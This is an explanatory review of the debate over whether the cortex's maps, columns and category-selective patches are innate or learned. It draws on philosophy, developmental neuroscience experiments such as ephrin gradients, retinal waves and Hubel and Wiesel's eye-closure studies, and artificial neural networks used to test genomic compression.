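# Is brain structure innate or learned? Nativist and empiricist accounts, and what trained neural networks can test

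## The dispute, and the brain structure it concerns

Different parts of the human cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of nerve cells that covers the brain, do different jobs. One patch responds strongly to faces, another to places and another to written words, and each patch is in much the same position from person to person. Nativists and empiricists disagree about where this division of labour comes from. Nativists hold that development relies on many innate structures or learning systems specialised for particular domains, such as faces, numbers or language. Empiricists hold that it relies mainly on a few innate general-purpose learning systems plus experience. The dispute began in philosophy as an argument about ideas and knowledge, and now draws on genetics, brain scans of infants, studies of animals raised under controlled conditions, and artificial neural networks.

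### Areas, maps, columns and patches

The cortex is two to four millimetres thick and in most places has six layers of cells. Neuroscientists divide it into areas according to the cells in each, its connections, and what makes its neurons fire. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Signals from the ears and the skin pass through other parts of the thalamus to their own areas of the cortex. The many visual areas beyond V1 form two broad streams. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain and deals with what an object is. The dorsal stream runs up towards the crown and deals with where the object is and how to act on it.

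Many areas contain a topographic map, a layout in which neighbouring cortex represents neighbouring parts of a sensory surface. In the cortex that handles touch, the neurons for the index finger lie beside those for the middle finger. In V1 the surface is the retina, and neuroscientists call such a map retinotopic. The centre of gaze takes up far more of the map than the edge of vision. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes how the map also repeats. V1 projects to the cortex next to it in mirror image, that area projects onwards in mirror image again, and the series continues into regions that researchers once thought had no spatial layout.

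Orientation columns are a much finer kind of order. A typical neuron in V1 responds best to an edge at one particular tilt. In cats, monkeys and humans, the neurons directly above and below it, through the full depth of the cortex, prefer roughly the same tilt, and together they form a column. The preferred tilt shifts gradually from one column to the next, covering the whole range in about a millimetre of cortex. The columns sit within the retinotopic map, and each small region of the visual field has a full set of them.

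The category-selective regions lie further along the ventral stream. They are patches of cortex that respond much more to one category than to others. Researchers usually find them by showing people pictures during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. There are patches for faces, places and bodies, and people who can read also have one for words. In humans the patches lie in and around the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe. In macaque monkeys the face and body patches lie along a groove on the side of the temporal lobe, and their locations are again consistent from one monkey to the next.

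Arcaro and Livingstone point out that regularities of experience, and not only genetic design, could produce that consistency, since nearly every infant sees faces early and often. Researchers also cannot tell from adult anatomy which property of the stimulus first set the layout, because so many properties go together. The face patches lie in cortex that represents the centre of gaze, and that cortex also prefers curved shapes. The scene patches lie in cortex that represents the edge of vision, and they prefer straight lines and corners.

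### From Locke and Leibniz to neural networks

The modern argument starts with Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Locke asks the reader to suppose the mind is "white paper, void of all characters", and says that experience supplies all the materials of thought, some through the senses and some through the mind's observation of its own workings. He also had an argument from economy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008) sets out. Both sides accept that people learn from experience, so if experience alone can account for knowledge, innate ideas are unnecessary.

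Leibniz replied in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, 2005) that the senses supply only instances, and that no number of instances can show that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw night follow day within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same near the North Pole. Truths of arithmetic and geometry do hold without exception, so Leibniz concluded that their proof must rest on principles within the mind. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still has to carve the block, but the veins dispose it towards that shape over others. This image is closer than the white paper to how biologists now describe innate structure, as a bias in development that still needs work to bring it out.

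Locke's side mostly prevailed for more than two centuries. Nativism returned in the second half of the twentieth century, when the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not acquire grammar without innate equipment for it. Psychologists who study infants then made similar arguments about how children understand objects, number and other minds. In the 1980s and 1990s, a group of researchers who worked with artificial neural networks challenged these arguments, and the later success of much larger networks has renewed the dispute. In 2017, a team at Google DeepMind described its program for the board game Go as learning "tabula rasa", the old phrase for a blank slate, although the program began with the rules of Go and a procedure for searching through possible moves.

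### What the two sides disagree about

That program illustrates why "is there anything innate?" is a poor way to put the question. A mind with no innate structure could not learn at all. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015) quotes this remark and proposes a better dividing line, which the definitions above use. Both sides accept innate structure and learning, but they differ over whether the innate part consists mostly of general-purpose systems or also includes many special-purpose ones.

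Their example is how a child comes to think about number and about agents, meaning beings that act on goals. On a typical empiricist account, the same learning system produces both sorts of concept, and they differ because the child's experiences of people and of quantities differ. On a nativist account, the child also learns, but may have one innate system for learning about agents and another for learning about number, so the difference between the concepts comes as much from the learner as from the input. Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, describes how an animal that falls ill soon after eating something will avoid that taste for a long time. The animal learns the aversion, but the mechanism that pairs tastes with sickness looks like an innate adaptation for learning one very specific kind of thing.

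Both views come in degrees. At one extreme, the philosopher Jerry Fodor once held that nearly every concept with its own word is innate, including CARBURETOR, but later gave up this position. At the other, the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that all concepts are learned. Hardly anyone now holds Fodor's earlier view, and most of the debate is between these extremes. Laurence and Margolis also deny that empiricism is the default which nativists must disprove, because the structure of the mind is a factual matter and both sides need evidence. Their main argument from neuroscience, the argument from neural wiring, is that nativism best explains the limits on the brain's ability to reorganise itself.

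In later work they recast the question as one about an inventory. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, use the term "acquisition base" for all the psychological structures that a person does not learn and from which the person goes on to acquire every concept. An empiricist's list holds little beyond sensory and motor representations and domain-general learning mechanisms. A nativist's list also has abstract representations and domain-specific mechanisms. (They call the nativist position "rationalism", as do Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*.)

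The inventory is useful for thinking about cortex because it separates a brain region from whatever produces it. Suppose that newborns have an inborn tendency to look at faces, and that an all-purpose learning process then builds a face patch from what they see. The patch would be learned. The tendency would support the nativist account if it were tuned to faces, because it would then be a domain-specific item in the acquisition base, and the empiricist account if it were only a preference for round, high-contrast things. Newborn monkeys and humans do prefer to look at face-like images, and whether that preference is specific to faces is one of the points on which nativists and empiricists disagree.

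### Three ways for structure to be innate

Calling a feature of the brain innate also leaves open what kind of feature it is. Jeffrey Elman and five co-authors offered a classification in a 1996 book and summarised it in *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998). They order the kinds by how much information the genes would have to contribute.

Innate representation, the strongest form of innateness, would mean that the detailed pattern of connections between cortical neurons holds knowledge before any experience. For example, circuitry in the language areas would already encode a rule of grammar. Innate architecture means the structure of the system that does the learning: its types of neuron, the layers and density of cells in each region, and the large-scale pathways between regions. Neurons in V1, for instance, are exceptionally densely packed, and this density seems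 to be set while the cells are forming, before any signal arrives from the eyes. Innate timing means the schedule of development. Fibres from the thalamus reach the visual and auditory cortex at different stages, and such differences can affect which region is ready to take on a task.

Bates and colleagues accept innate architecture and timing but find very little evidence for innate representation in the cortex. Part of their case is that the brain has around 10^14 connections, far more than a genome could list one by one. They put the number of human genes at about a million, and biologists have since lowered the count of protein-coding genes to roughly 20,000, which widens the gap. But this argument only rules out a genome that specifies each connection separately, which no one needs to defend. A chemical gradient across a sheet of cells can order a whole map with very few genes.

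Innate architecture can affect a particular ability without being specialised for it. Bates and colleagues suggest that the left temporal cortex ends up handling language because it starts out better at extracting fine perceptual detail. Language would then have a usual place in the brain without any innate knowledge of language. But architecture could also support the nativist. An inborn pathway between a future face region and circuits for social behaviour would contain no knowledge of faces, yet it would still be a special-purpose arrangement. Bates and colleagues hold that strong nativist claims need innate representation, but a nativist who relies on specialised learning systems can do without it.

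### What "innate" can mean

The word "innate" is also ambiguous. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in 1991, and he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions, of which they thought eight worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reviews this work and explains how the ambiguity misleads researchers, who show that a trait is innate in one sense and then assume without evidence that it is innate in another. For example, a trait present at birth may still be highly sensitive to the environment.

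Asking whether a cortical structure is innate combines five separate questions: whether it is present at birth, whether genes specify it, whether it develops without learning, whether all members of the species have it, and whether it is hard to alter. The answers can differ for a single structure, as they do for the word region, the patch of cortex that responds to text. Newborns and adults who never learned to read don't have this region, so it is neither present at birth nor universal, and it depends on learning. Genes cannot have specified it for reading, because writing is too recent an invention for evolution to have produced a dedicated region. Yet it appears in much the same place across literate people, and damage there impairs an adult's reading, so the mature brain does not simply shift reading to another area. A structure can therefore have a fixed location, and cause a specific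 deficit when damaged, without being innate.

According to Arcaro and Livingstone, the word region's location comes from maps that exist before birth, while its response to text comes from experience. Genes may therefore help determine where the region goes without determining what it does. The retinotopic map in V1, by contrast, is itself present before birth. Chemical gradients lay it out roughly, and it survives even when abnormal experience changes other features of V1. But spontaneous activity in the unborn animal also refines the map, and whether that counts as learning depends on how broadly the word is used. Genetic causation does not settle the matter either, since it is neither necessary nor sufficient for innateness, according to *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* on The Brains Blog.

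Experts share these confusions. In a questionnaire about birdsong, Paul Griffiths and colleagues varied whether a song was insensitive to the environment, typical of the species, or useful to the bird. Any one of these made laypeople more willing to call the song innate. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave the questions to scientists and found that scientific training made no difference. The sample of scientists was small, and birdsong is a single example, but the result fits the way researchers shift between senses of "innate" in the literature.

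### Who holds what

Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, both developmental psychologists, are the best-known nativists about infants' minds. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* compares their theories. Carey posits three innate systems of "core cognition", for objects, agents and number. Spelke posits six, for objects, number, places, the forms of things, agents, and social beings. Much of their evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let infants a few months old watch a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest, then put a block in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the hidden block than when the block stopped it, which suggests that they expected solid objects to block each other. The result shows that this expectation comes early,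 but not that it is unlearned, because the infants had already had months of looking at solid objects. Nativists must also argue that those months could not have been enough to learn it.

Laurence and Margolis think six systems are too few. Their list of likely domains includes space, number, food, disease, kinship and danger. They also expect the acquisition base to include smaller items, such as biases in attention and memory.

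On the empiricist side, Elman and colleagues described the cortex as "an organ of plasticity" whose representations emerge during development. Uri Hasson, a neuroscientist at Princeton, has argued more recently that brains and artificial networks can both succeed by fitting an enormous number of adjustable connections to dense samples of the world. Justin Wood, a psychologist who raises newborn chicks in controlled visual environments, has argued that generic learning from early experience can produce abilities that others had attributed to innate knowledge. None of these researchers thinks the brain starts as a blank slate.

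Two further positions are closer to the middle. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, defends origin empiricism, the view that ideas come from experience but the faculties that work on them, such as memory and imagination, may be innate as long as they are general-purpose. He reads Locke and Hume as holding much the same view, so he objects to how Gary Marcus, a psychologist and committed nativist, describes empiricism. Marcus wrote cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for algorithms, r for formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In his account, an empiricist sets k and r to zero and keeps a to a bare minimum. Buckner thinks an empiricist can accept a good deal more innate structure than that. He also places nativism and empiricism on a continuum, and admits that what counts as general depends partly on how one counts. An innate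 concept of OBJECT applies far more widely than an innate concept of DISEASE, and one referee could call a view "slightly nativist" that another would call "mostly empiricist".

Arcaro and Livingstone argue that the newborn's cortex already has an innate hierarchy of topographic maps with rough preferences for the size and curvature of shapes, and that experience acting on those maps produces the patches for faces, places and words. By Laurence and Margolis's definition, this account leans towards empiricism, because a map of visual space serves every kind of object equally. It looks like a compromise because it also gives genes a large role in where the patches form.

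### Artificial neural networks

Buckner proposes to make progress by building some artificial learners on nativist principles and others on empiricist ones, and comparing the results. Most such learners are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input x by its connection's weight w, adds up the results and another adjustable number b, and passes the total through a fixed function f, so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The architecture is how many units there are, how many layers they form, and which connect to which. The training data are the examples the network receives, such as a million photographs. The objective is the quantity that training improves, such as how often the network labels photographs correctly. In self-supervised learning, the target comes from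 the data themselves, with no human labels, as when a network has to produce similar outputs for neighbouring frames of a video. Training usually starts from random weights. A learning algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the objective, shifts all the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats this many thousands of times. In Elman and colleagues' terms, a network that starts with random weights has no innate representations. But its designers have fixed its architecture, objective and learning algorithm in advance, so even a network that learns all it knows about faces from photographs begins with a good deal built in.

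## What genes specify and what activity before birth adds

No genome could list the brain's connections one by one, which Elman and his co-authors counted as evidence against innate knowledge in the cortex. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates the shortfall. DNA has four letters, so each position can hold two bits, and the genome's roughly 3 × 10^9 positions can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 10^3 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, so it has at least 10^14 connections. Specifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list needs at least 37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits. This is about 620,000 times the genome's capacity, even if the whole genome were used for the list.

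Even a genome as large as the marbled lungfish's, which has over 40 times as much DNA as a human's, would be about 15,000 times too small. For a very small brain, though, the genome can be large enough. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection among them takes about 9 × 10^4 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimated the capacity of the worm's genome at about 2 × 10^8 bits, enough to hold that table two thousand times.

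Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. In his view, the genome holds rules for wiring a brain, and a short rule can wire any number of neurons. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size.

Short rules can produce quite specific results. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in tunnel length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. So the size of the genome limits the form innate structure can take, but it does not imply that innate structure must be general-purpose.

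### A small network that generates a larger one

A grid is easy to compress because it repeats. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues asked whether a compact rule could also produce wiring that does a particular job. They used two artificial networks, a larger one that performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller one that acts as its genome. Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the marker molecules on a cell's surface. The smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the entire larger network.

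The aim is to minimise J = E₀(G) + γH(G), where G is the genome, E₀ is the larger network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice the researchers fixed the genome's size and minimised the error. They trained the larger network briefly on the task, trained the smaller one to approximate the resulting weights, and started the larger network again from those approximate weights. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the digit task.

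| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the ability depended on how the small network had arranged the weights. On one video game, a network they had compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start.

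Zador had suggested that compressing wiring into a small genome would favour general rules, which would carry over to new tasks. Tests of this idea gave mixed results. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise pictures of clothing. A genome for photographs sped up learning to recognise house numbers, but the benefit came from the early layers of the network, and transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. A compressed genome can evidently hold content that suits only one task.

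This is only a limited proof of possibility. The method compresses by a factor of hundreds or thousands, whereas a human brain would need a factor of hundreds of thousands. Each generation's trained weights also feed back into the genome, as if parents could pass on what they had learned, which does not happen in real evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues do not offer their method as a model of how brains develop.

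### Protomap and protocortex

In the late 1980s neurobiologists had two main hypotheses about how the cortex becomes divided into areas. Cortical neurons form in a layer deep in the embryo's brain and then move outwards along long supporting cells. Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988 that the dividing cells in this deep layer already differ according to their position, and that their offspring carry the difference to the surface. A rough map of the future areas, which he called a protomap, would then exist before any fibres arrive from the thalamus. Dennis O'Leary proposed in 1989 that the early cortex is a protocortex, much the same all over, and that the incoming fibres give each part its character. Each hypothesis allowed some role for the mechanism emphasised by the other.

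The protocortex hypothesis is separate from the empiricist one, though the two sound similar. Genes also guide the fibres from the thalamus, so an area could get its character from those fibres without any influence from experience.

Transplant experiments supported O'Leary's view. In 1991 he and Bradley Schlaggar moved pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch cortex of newborn rats. Fibres from the thalamus grew into the grafts, which then formed barrels, clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex normally has no barrels. The experiments that rerouted ferrets' visual signals to the auditory cortex also support his view. Evidence for the protomap came from mice without the gene *Gbx2*, in which fibres from the thalamus fail to reach the cortex. Emiko Miyashita-Lin, John Rubenstein and colleagues reported in 1999 that the genes that mark different cortical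 regions still switched on in their usual places in these mice. The mice die at birth, so the experiment could not show whether the areas would have matured.

Researchers then looked for the molecules that a protomap would need. These include transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, such as those encoded by the genes *Emx2* and *Pax6*. Arcaro and Livingstone describe how gradients of such factors position the visual, motor and auditory areas. In the embryonic cortex, *Emx2* is most active towards the back and *Pax6* towards the front. In 2000 O'Leary, Kathryn Bishop and Guy Goudreau examined mouse embryos that lacked one gene or the other. Without *Emx2*, the areas at the front expanded and the visual area at the back shrank, while without *Pax6* the shift went the other way.

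Those mice also die around birth. In 2004 O'Leary's group bred mice that survived with extra *Emx2* in the developing cortex. Their V1 was larger, and their touch and motor areas were smaller and further forward, but the cortex as a whole was its normal size. The evidence that *Pax6* helps position the areas is weaker, because in a later experiment extra *Pax6* hardly moved them.

In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove used electrical pulses to get DNA into the cells of mouse embryos in the womb, which let them change how much FGF8 the cortex made and where. FGF8 is a signalling protein that cells at the front edge of the embryonic cortex release. Extra FGF8 at the front shifted the boundaries between areas backwards, and blocking it shifted them forwards. When they added a second source at the back, some of the mice grew a partial second set of barrels. The barrels map the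 whiskers, so these mice had part of the body map twice.

The duplicated map is strong evidence that a chemical signal within the cortex sets the layout. But barrels also need fibres from the thalamus to form, so neither hypothesis is sufficient alone. The gradients only distinguish front from back and side from middle. They help determine which part of the sheet will handle sight or touch, but nothing in these experiments shows that they specify an area for processing faces. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that areas beyond the primary ones need no individual genetic instructions, because each can form by repeating the mirror-image step that links V1 to its neighbour. They add that researchers understand this later stage less well.

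### How ephrins orient maps

Other molecules order the map within an area. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of amphibians and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back, but the animals lunged in the wrong direction for food and did not learn to correct the error. Sperry concluded that each fibre had followed chemical labels back to its original place in the brain.

Ephrins and their receptors, which sit on cell surfaces, turned out to be among these labels. In the mouse, ganglion cells (the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve) carry more of the receptor EphA the nearer they are to the temple side of the retina. One of their targets is the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, where ephrin-A increases from front to back. Ephrin-A repels fibres with a lot of EphA, so those fibres stop near the front and the others go further. In 2000 Arthur Brown,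 Greg Lemke and colleagues added receptor to about half the ganglion cells, scattered across the retina. The colliculus then contained two maps, one behind the other. A fibre's destination must therefore depend on how much receptor it has compared with other fibres, and one pair of gradients can order tens of thousands of fibres.

The cortex uses the same system. Jianhua Cang, Michael Stryker and colleagues reported in 2005 that in mice without three of the ephrin-As, V1 was shifted, rotated and compressed, and its map was less orderly. Adding ephrin-A5 to the cortex beside V1 moved the map. Some order remained without the three ephrins, so other factors also contribute.

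### Brains that assemble without synaptic transmission

Gradients could in principle do all this before neurons begin to communicate. The hardest test comes from mice that lack Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need in order to release neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals across synapses. Heeroma, Roelandse and colleagues describe these mice in *Trophic support delays but does not prevent cell-intrinsic degeneration of neurons*. Their neurons can still fire, but they release no neurotransmitter, either spontaneously or in response to a signal. The mice cannot move or breathe, and they die at birth. In the embryo, however, the brain forms its layers, long fibre pathways and first synapses normally. Once the synapses have formed, the brain begins to degenerate, starting with the regions that matured first.

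A closer count showed that the mutants' brains were not entirely normal. In *Studies on the role of synaptic activity in synapse development*, Bouwman (2006) used an electron microscope to examine the outermost layer of the cortex, which is still intact in the mutants just before birth. Sixteen days after conception, the mutants' synapses had the usual size and structure, but there were only a third as many as in other embryos. By day 18 there were a fifth as many. Synapses in the other embryos had also gained more of the small sacs that store neurotransmitter, while those in the mutants had not. Bouwman concludes that neurons need to release neurotransmitter to keep synapses, but not to form them. Neuroscience News' *Closer Look at Brain Circuits Reveals Important Role of Genetics* (2017) reports a similar result from the Scripps Research Institute for excitatory signals in the hippocampus,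 a region involved in memory.

The degeneration shows how easy it is to misread a knockout, an animal in which researchers have disabled a gene. The laboratory first proposed that the neurons died because they lacked synaptic activity. Heeroma and colleagues tested this by growing mutant neurons among normal ones, which could send them signals, and the mutant neurons died just as soon. They then removed the gene from a single type of neuron in otherwise normal mice, and only those neurons died. Munc18-1 must therefore also keep neurons alive, regardless of the signals they receive.

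A knockout can show that a process needs a gene, but not that the gene holds the information that gives the result its form. Unplugging a computer stops a program in the same way, even though the power cable doesn't contain the program. The experiments with FGF8 and extra EphA receptor are more informative than a simple deletion because they changed the position or amount of a signal, and the layout changed to match. A knockout with no visible effect is also hard to interpret because a related gene may have done the same job, which is why Cang and Stryker's group removed three ephrins together.

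The Munc18-1 mice die at birth, so no one can test whether their circuits would have worked. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, avoided this problem by using zebrafish. They kept embryos in an anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day, while the visual system forms. They then washed the drug out and showed the fish moving stripes. Normal larvae turn to follow such stripes, which helps them hold their place in a current, and 96% of their turns are in the right direction. For the treated fish, the figure was 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day.

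When the researchers recorded from the brain during the recovery, neurons preferred one direction of motion as soon as they responded to motion at all, which is evidence against rapid learning as the cause of the improvement. Barabási and colleagues conclude that this circuit needs no firing to develop. The treated fish still swam less than half as often as others, and many had deformed bodies. The drug also left other kinds of signalling intact, including the spontaneous release of neurotransmitter. The finding concerns a reflex in six-day-old fish and may not apply to the cortex of a mammal.

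### Retinal waves

In mammals, activity does change the maps before the eyes can see. The best-studied form of this activity is the retinal wave, a burst of firing that spreads across part of the retina over a few seconds and then dies out. In newborn mice, most waves come from starburst amacrine cells, neurons in the inner retina that fire spontaneously and release the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, which excites their neighbours and the ganglion cells. Markus Meister, Carla Shatz and colleagues recorded the waves in 1991 by laying retinas from newborn ferrets and fetal cats on a grid of electrodes. In 2012 James Ackman, Timothy Burbridge and Michael Crair imaged them in living newborn mice and saw the activity travel on to the colliculus and the visual cortex. Mice have these waves after birth because they are born at an early stage of development and open their eyes about two weeks later,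 whereas monkeys have them in the womb.

Retinal waves could refine a map because they make neighbouring ganglion cells fire together, while distant cells fire at different times. Waves also start independently in the two eyes. A neuron that strengthens whichever inputs fire together will therefore end up with inputs from one small patch of one retina.

To test this, researchers used mice lacking β2, a part of the acetylcholine receptor that normal waves require. Todd McLaughlin, O'Leary and colleagues found in 2003 that the mutants' optic fibres reached roughly the right part of the colliculus but did not then draw in their branches to a compact spot. Cang, Stryker and colleagues found a similar loss of precision in V1 in 2005, and in 2008 they studied mice that also lacked the ephrin-As. In these mice, the map in V1 almost disappeared along the horizontal axis of the visual field but stayed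 fairly normal along the vertical one. Ephrins and waves together therefore account for nearly all of the map's order along the horizontal axis, and each can produce part of it alone.

The β2 mutation changes both the amount and the pattern of retinal firing, and it also affects the rest of the brain. In 2011, Hong-ping Xu, Crair and colleagues removed much of this confounding by restoring β2 only in the ganglion cells. Those mice had small, truncated waves but a normal overall amount of firing, and the fibres from the two eyes still failed to separate properly in the brain. This suggests that the pattern of activity is instructive, meaning that it shapes the result, and not merely permissive, which would mean that it keeps the cells healthy while something else does the shaping. The question remains open, at least for the two eyes, because of an earlier experiment in ferrets. In 2003, Andrew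 Huberman, Barbara Chapman and colleagues destroyed most of the starburst cells in newborn ferrets, which left neighbouring ganglion cells firing out of step, but the fibres from the two eyes still separated.

### Firing sequences in organoids

Researchers have also looked for self-generated activity in human brain organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, with no eyes, ears or body attached. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites. The neurons fired in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these fired in much the same order each time. The order vanished when the researchers shuffled the recorded firing times, and drugs that block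 excitatory synapses stopped the bursts.

In the final version of the study, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, van der Molen and colleagues report similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of touch cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures of cortical neurons that they had separated and allowed to reconnect. They conclude that the sequences come from an architecture that development sets up without experience. The flat cultures are the most informative comparison because their cells have the same genes as the cells in the slices but lack the arrangement produced by growing together in a tissue. The mix of cells also matters. *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* (2026) compared organoids that resemble the upper and lower parts of the mouse forebrain. Those resembling the lower part had more of one type of inhibitory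 neuron and developed networks with more distinct modules.

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes much further. In it, the senior author, Tal Sharf, says the findings suggest that evolution has found a way for the nervous system to construct a map for navigating the world. The recordings show that some neurons fire in a repeatable order, but they do not show a map, and no one knows whether a developing brain later uses that order to represent places, sounds or faces. An empiricist can accept this result, since a general-purpose learning system also needs organised tissue.

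### Classifying activity that the brain makes itself

Retinal waves are hard to classify as either innate or learned. An empiricist can call the process learning because the waves change connections through correlated firing, much as visual experience does later. A nativist can call the result innate because the retina that makes the waves grows under genetic control and has had no visual input yet. Marcus makes fun of arguments that either side could win by redefining terms, and reports that someone once told him the structure of the hand was learned. If "learning" is stretched to cover evolution, or "nativism" is narrowed to mean a literal blueprint for the whole brain, any evidence will fit.

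The pattern of activity before birth comes from inherited machinery and holds no information about the particular world the animal will live in. The brain is therefore not learning from it in the ordinary sense, which Zador restricts to the effects of an animal's own experience. But the process that turns the pattern into connections looks general-purpose. It strengthens inputs that fire together, which would work equally well on signals from an open eye, and researchers have trained artificial networks on simulated waves as if they were ordinary images.

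Laurence and Margolis distinguish nativist from empiricist accounts by how specialised the innate part is. A wave that only shows which points on the retina are neighbours helps with seeing anything at all, so it gives very little support to nativism about faces or objects. Some waves have more specific content. Xinxin Ge, Crair and colleagues reported in 2021 that shortly before a mouse opens its eyes, its waves tend to travel in the direction that images would move across the retina if the animal were running forward. Disrupting this bias altered how neurons in the colliculus later responded to motion. An innate signal for faces could work the same way. In 2003 James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen simulated a visual system that received internally generated patterns of three spots, arranged like two eyes and a mouth. The system came to prefer faces before it had seen any. No one has yet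 recorded such a pattern in a real brain.

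## Animals raised without normal sight or with rewired brains

Researchers have controlled what young animals see, and in some cases rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, to learn what seeing the world adds to the activity that the brain generates before birth. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began this work in the early 1960s. They had already discovered in adult cats that V1 neurons respond most strongly to edges at particular angles.

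### Kittens with closed eyes

In 1963 Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of a few kittens that had not yet seen any shapes, the youngest eight days old. The neurons responded sluggishly, and their responses soon weakened. Even so, many responded best to edges at one tilt, and neighbouring neurons responded best to similar tilts, as they do in adult cats. In 1974 Wiesel and Hubel found neurons arranged by tilt in orderly columns in infant macaques a few weeks old whose eyelids they had closed soon after birth.

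Horace Barlow and John Pettigrew disputed the result for kittens in 1971, because the neurons they recorded were not truly selective for tilt. Electrodes were part of the difficulty, because each samples very few neurons. In 1998 Michael Crair, Deda Gillespie and Michael Stryker used a camera to map a large stretch of V1. Kittens' eyes open about a week after birth, so the researchers compared kittens that could see with kittens whose eyelids they had sewn shut. Orientation maps were present by two weeks and developed identically in both groups until almost three weeks, so the maps form without vision. After that, the neurons of the kittens that could not see became less responsive and less selective, so vision is needed to maintain the map.

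Closing only one eye had a larger effect. In a normal cat, about four in five V1 neurons respond to both eyes. Wiesel and Hubel sewed one eye shut in young kittens and opened it two to three months later. Nearly every neuron then responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kittens behaved as if they were blind in the other eye, although its retina still worked. Closing an adult cat's eye for months had no such effect. Kittens were vulnerable from about the fourth week of age to the end of the third month, and early in that period three or four days of closure caused a marked change.

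In 1965, Wiesel and Hubel concluded that the two eyes compete for cortex, so that a closed eye loses most when the other is open. They had closed both eyes and found that most neurons still responded to light, though often abnormally. If connections withered only from disuse, closing both eyes should have harmed each eye's connections at least as much as closing one. Hubel, Wiesel and Simon LeVay later saw the result of this competition in the anatomy of macaques. In a macaque's V1, the fibres carrying signals from the two eyes end in alternating bands about half a millimetre wide, called ocular dominance columns. After early closure of one eye, its bands had narrowed and the open eye's had widened to match.

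### Whether the two eyes' columns form before vision

Competition can resize the columns without having created them. In 1978, LeVay, Stryker and Carla Shatz looked for the columns' origin by injecting a radioactive tracer into one eye of kittens of different ages. The tracer travels along the fibres to V1. In an adult cat, it marks the injected eye's columns and leaves gaps where the other eye's columns are. Kittens younger than about three weeks had no gaps. It seemed that the two eyes' fibres overlap at first, and that competition separates them while the kitten is learning to see.

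In very young kittens, however, the tracer also leaks between the two eyes' layers in the thalamus, which would hide any existing columns. Crair, Stryker and colleagues used other methods in 2001 and found columns by two weeks of age. The evidence from macaques is clearer. Jonathan Horton and Davina Hocking delivered monkeys by caesarean section about a week early and kept them in the dark, and in 1996 they reported that the columns already had an adult-like pattern.

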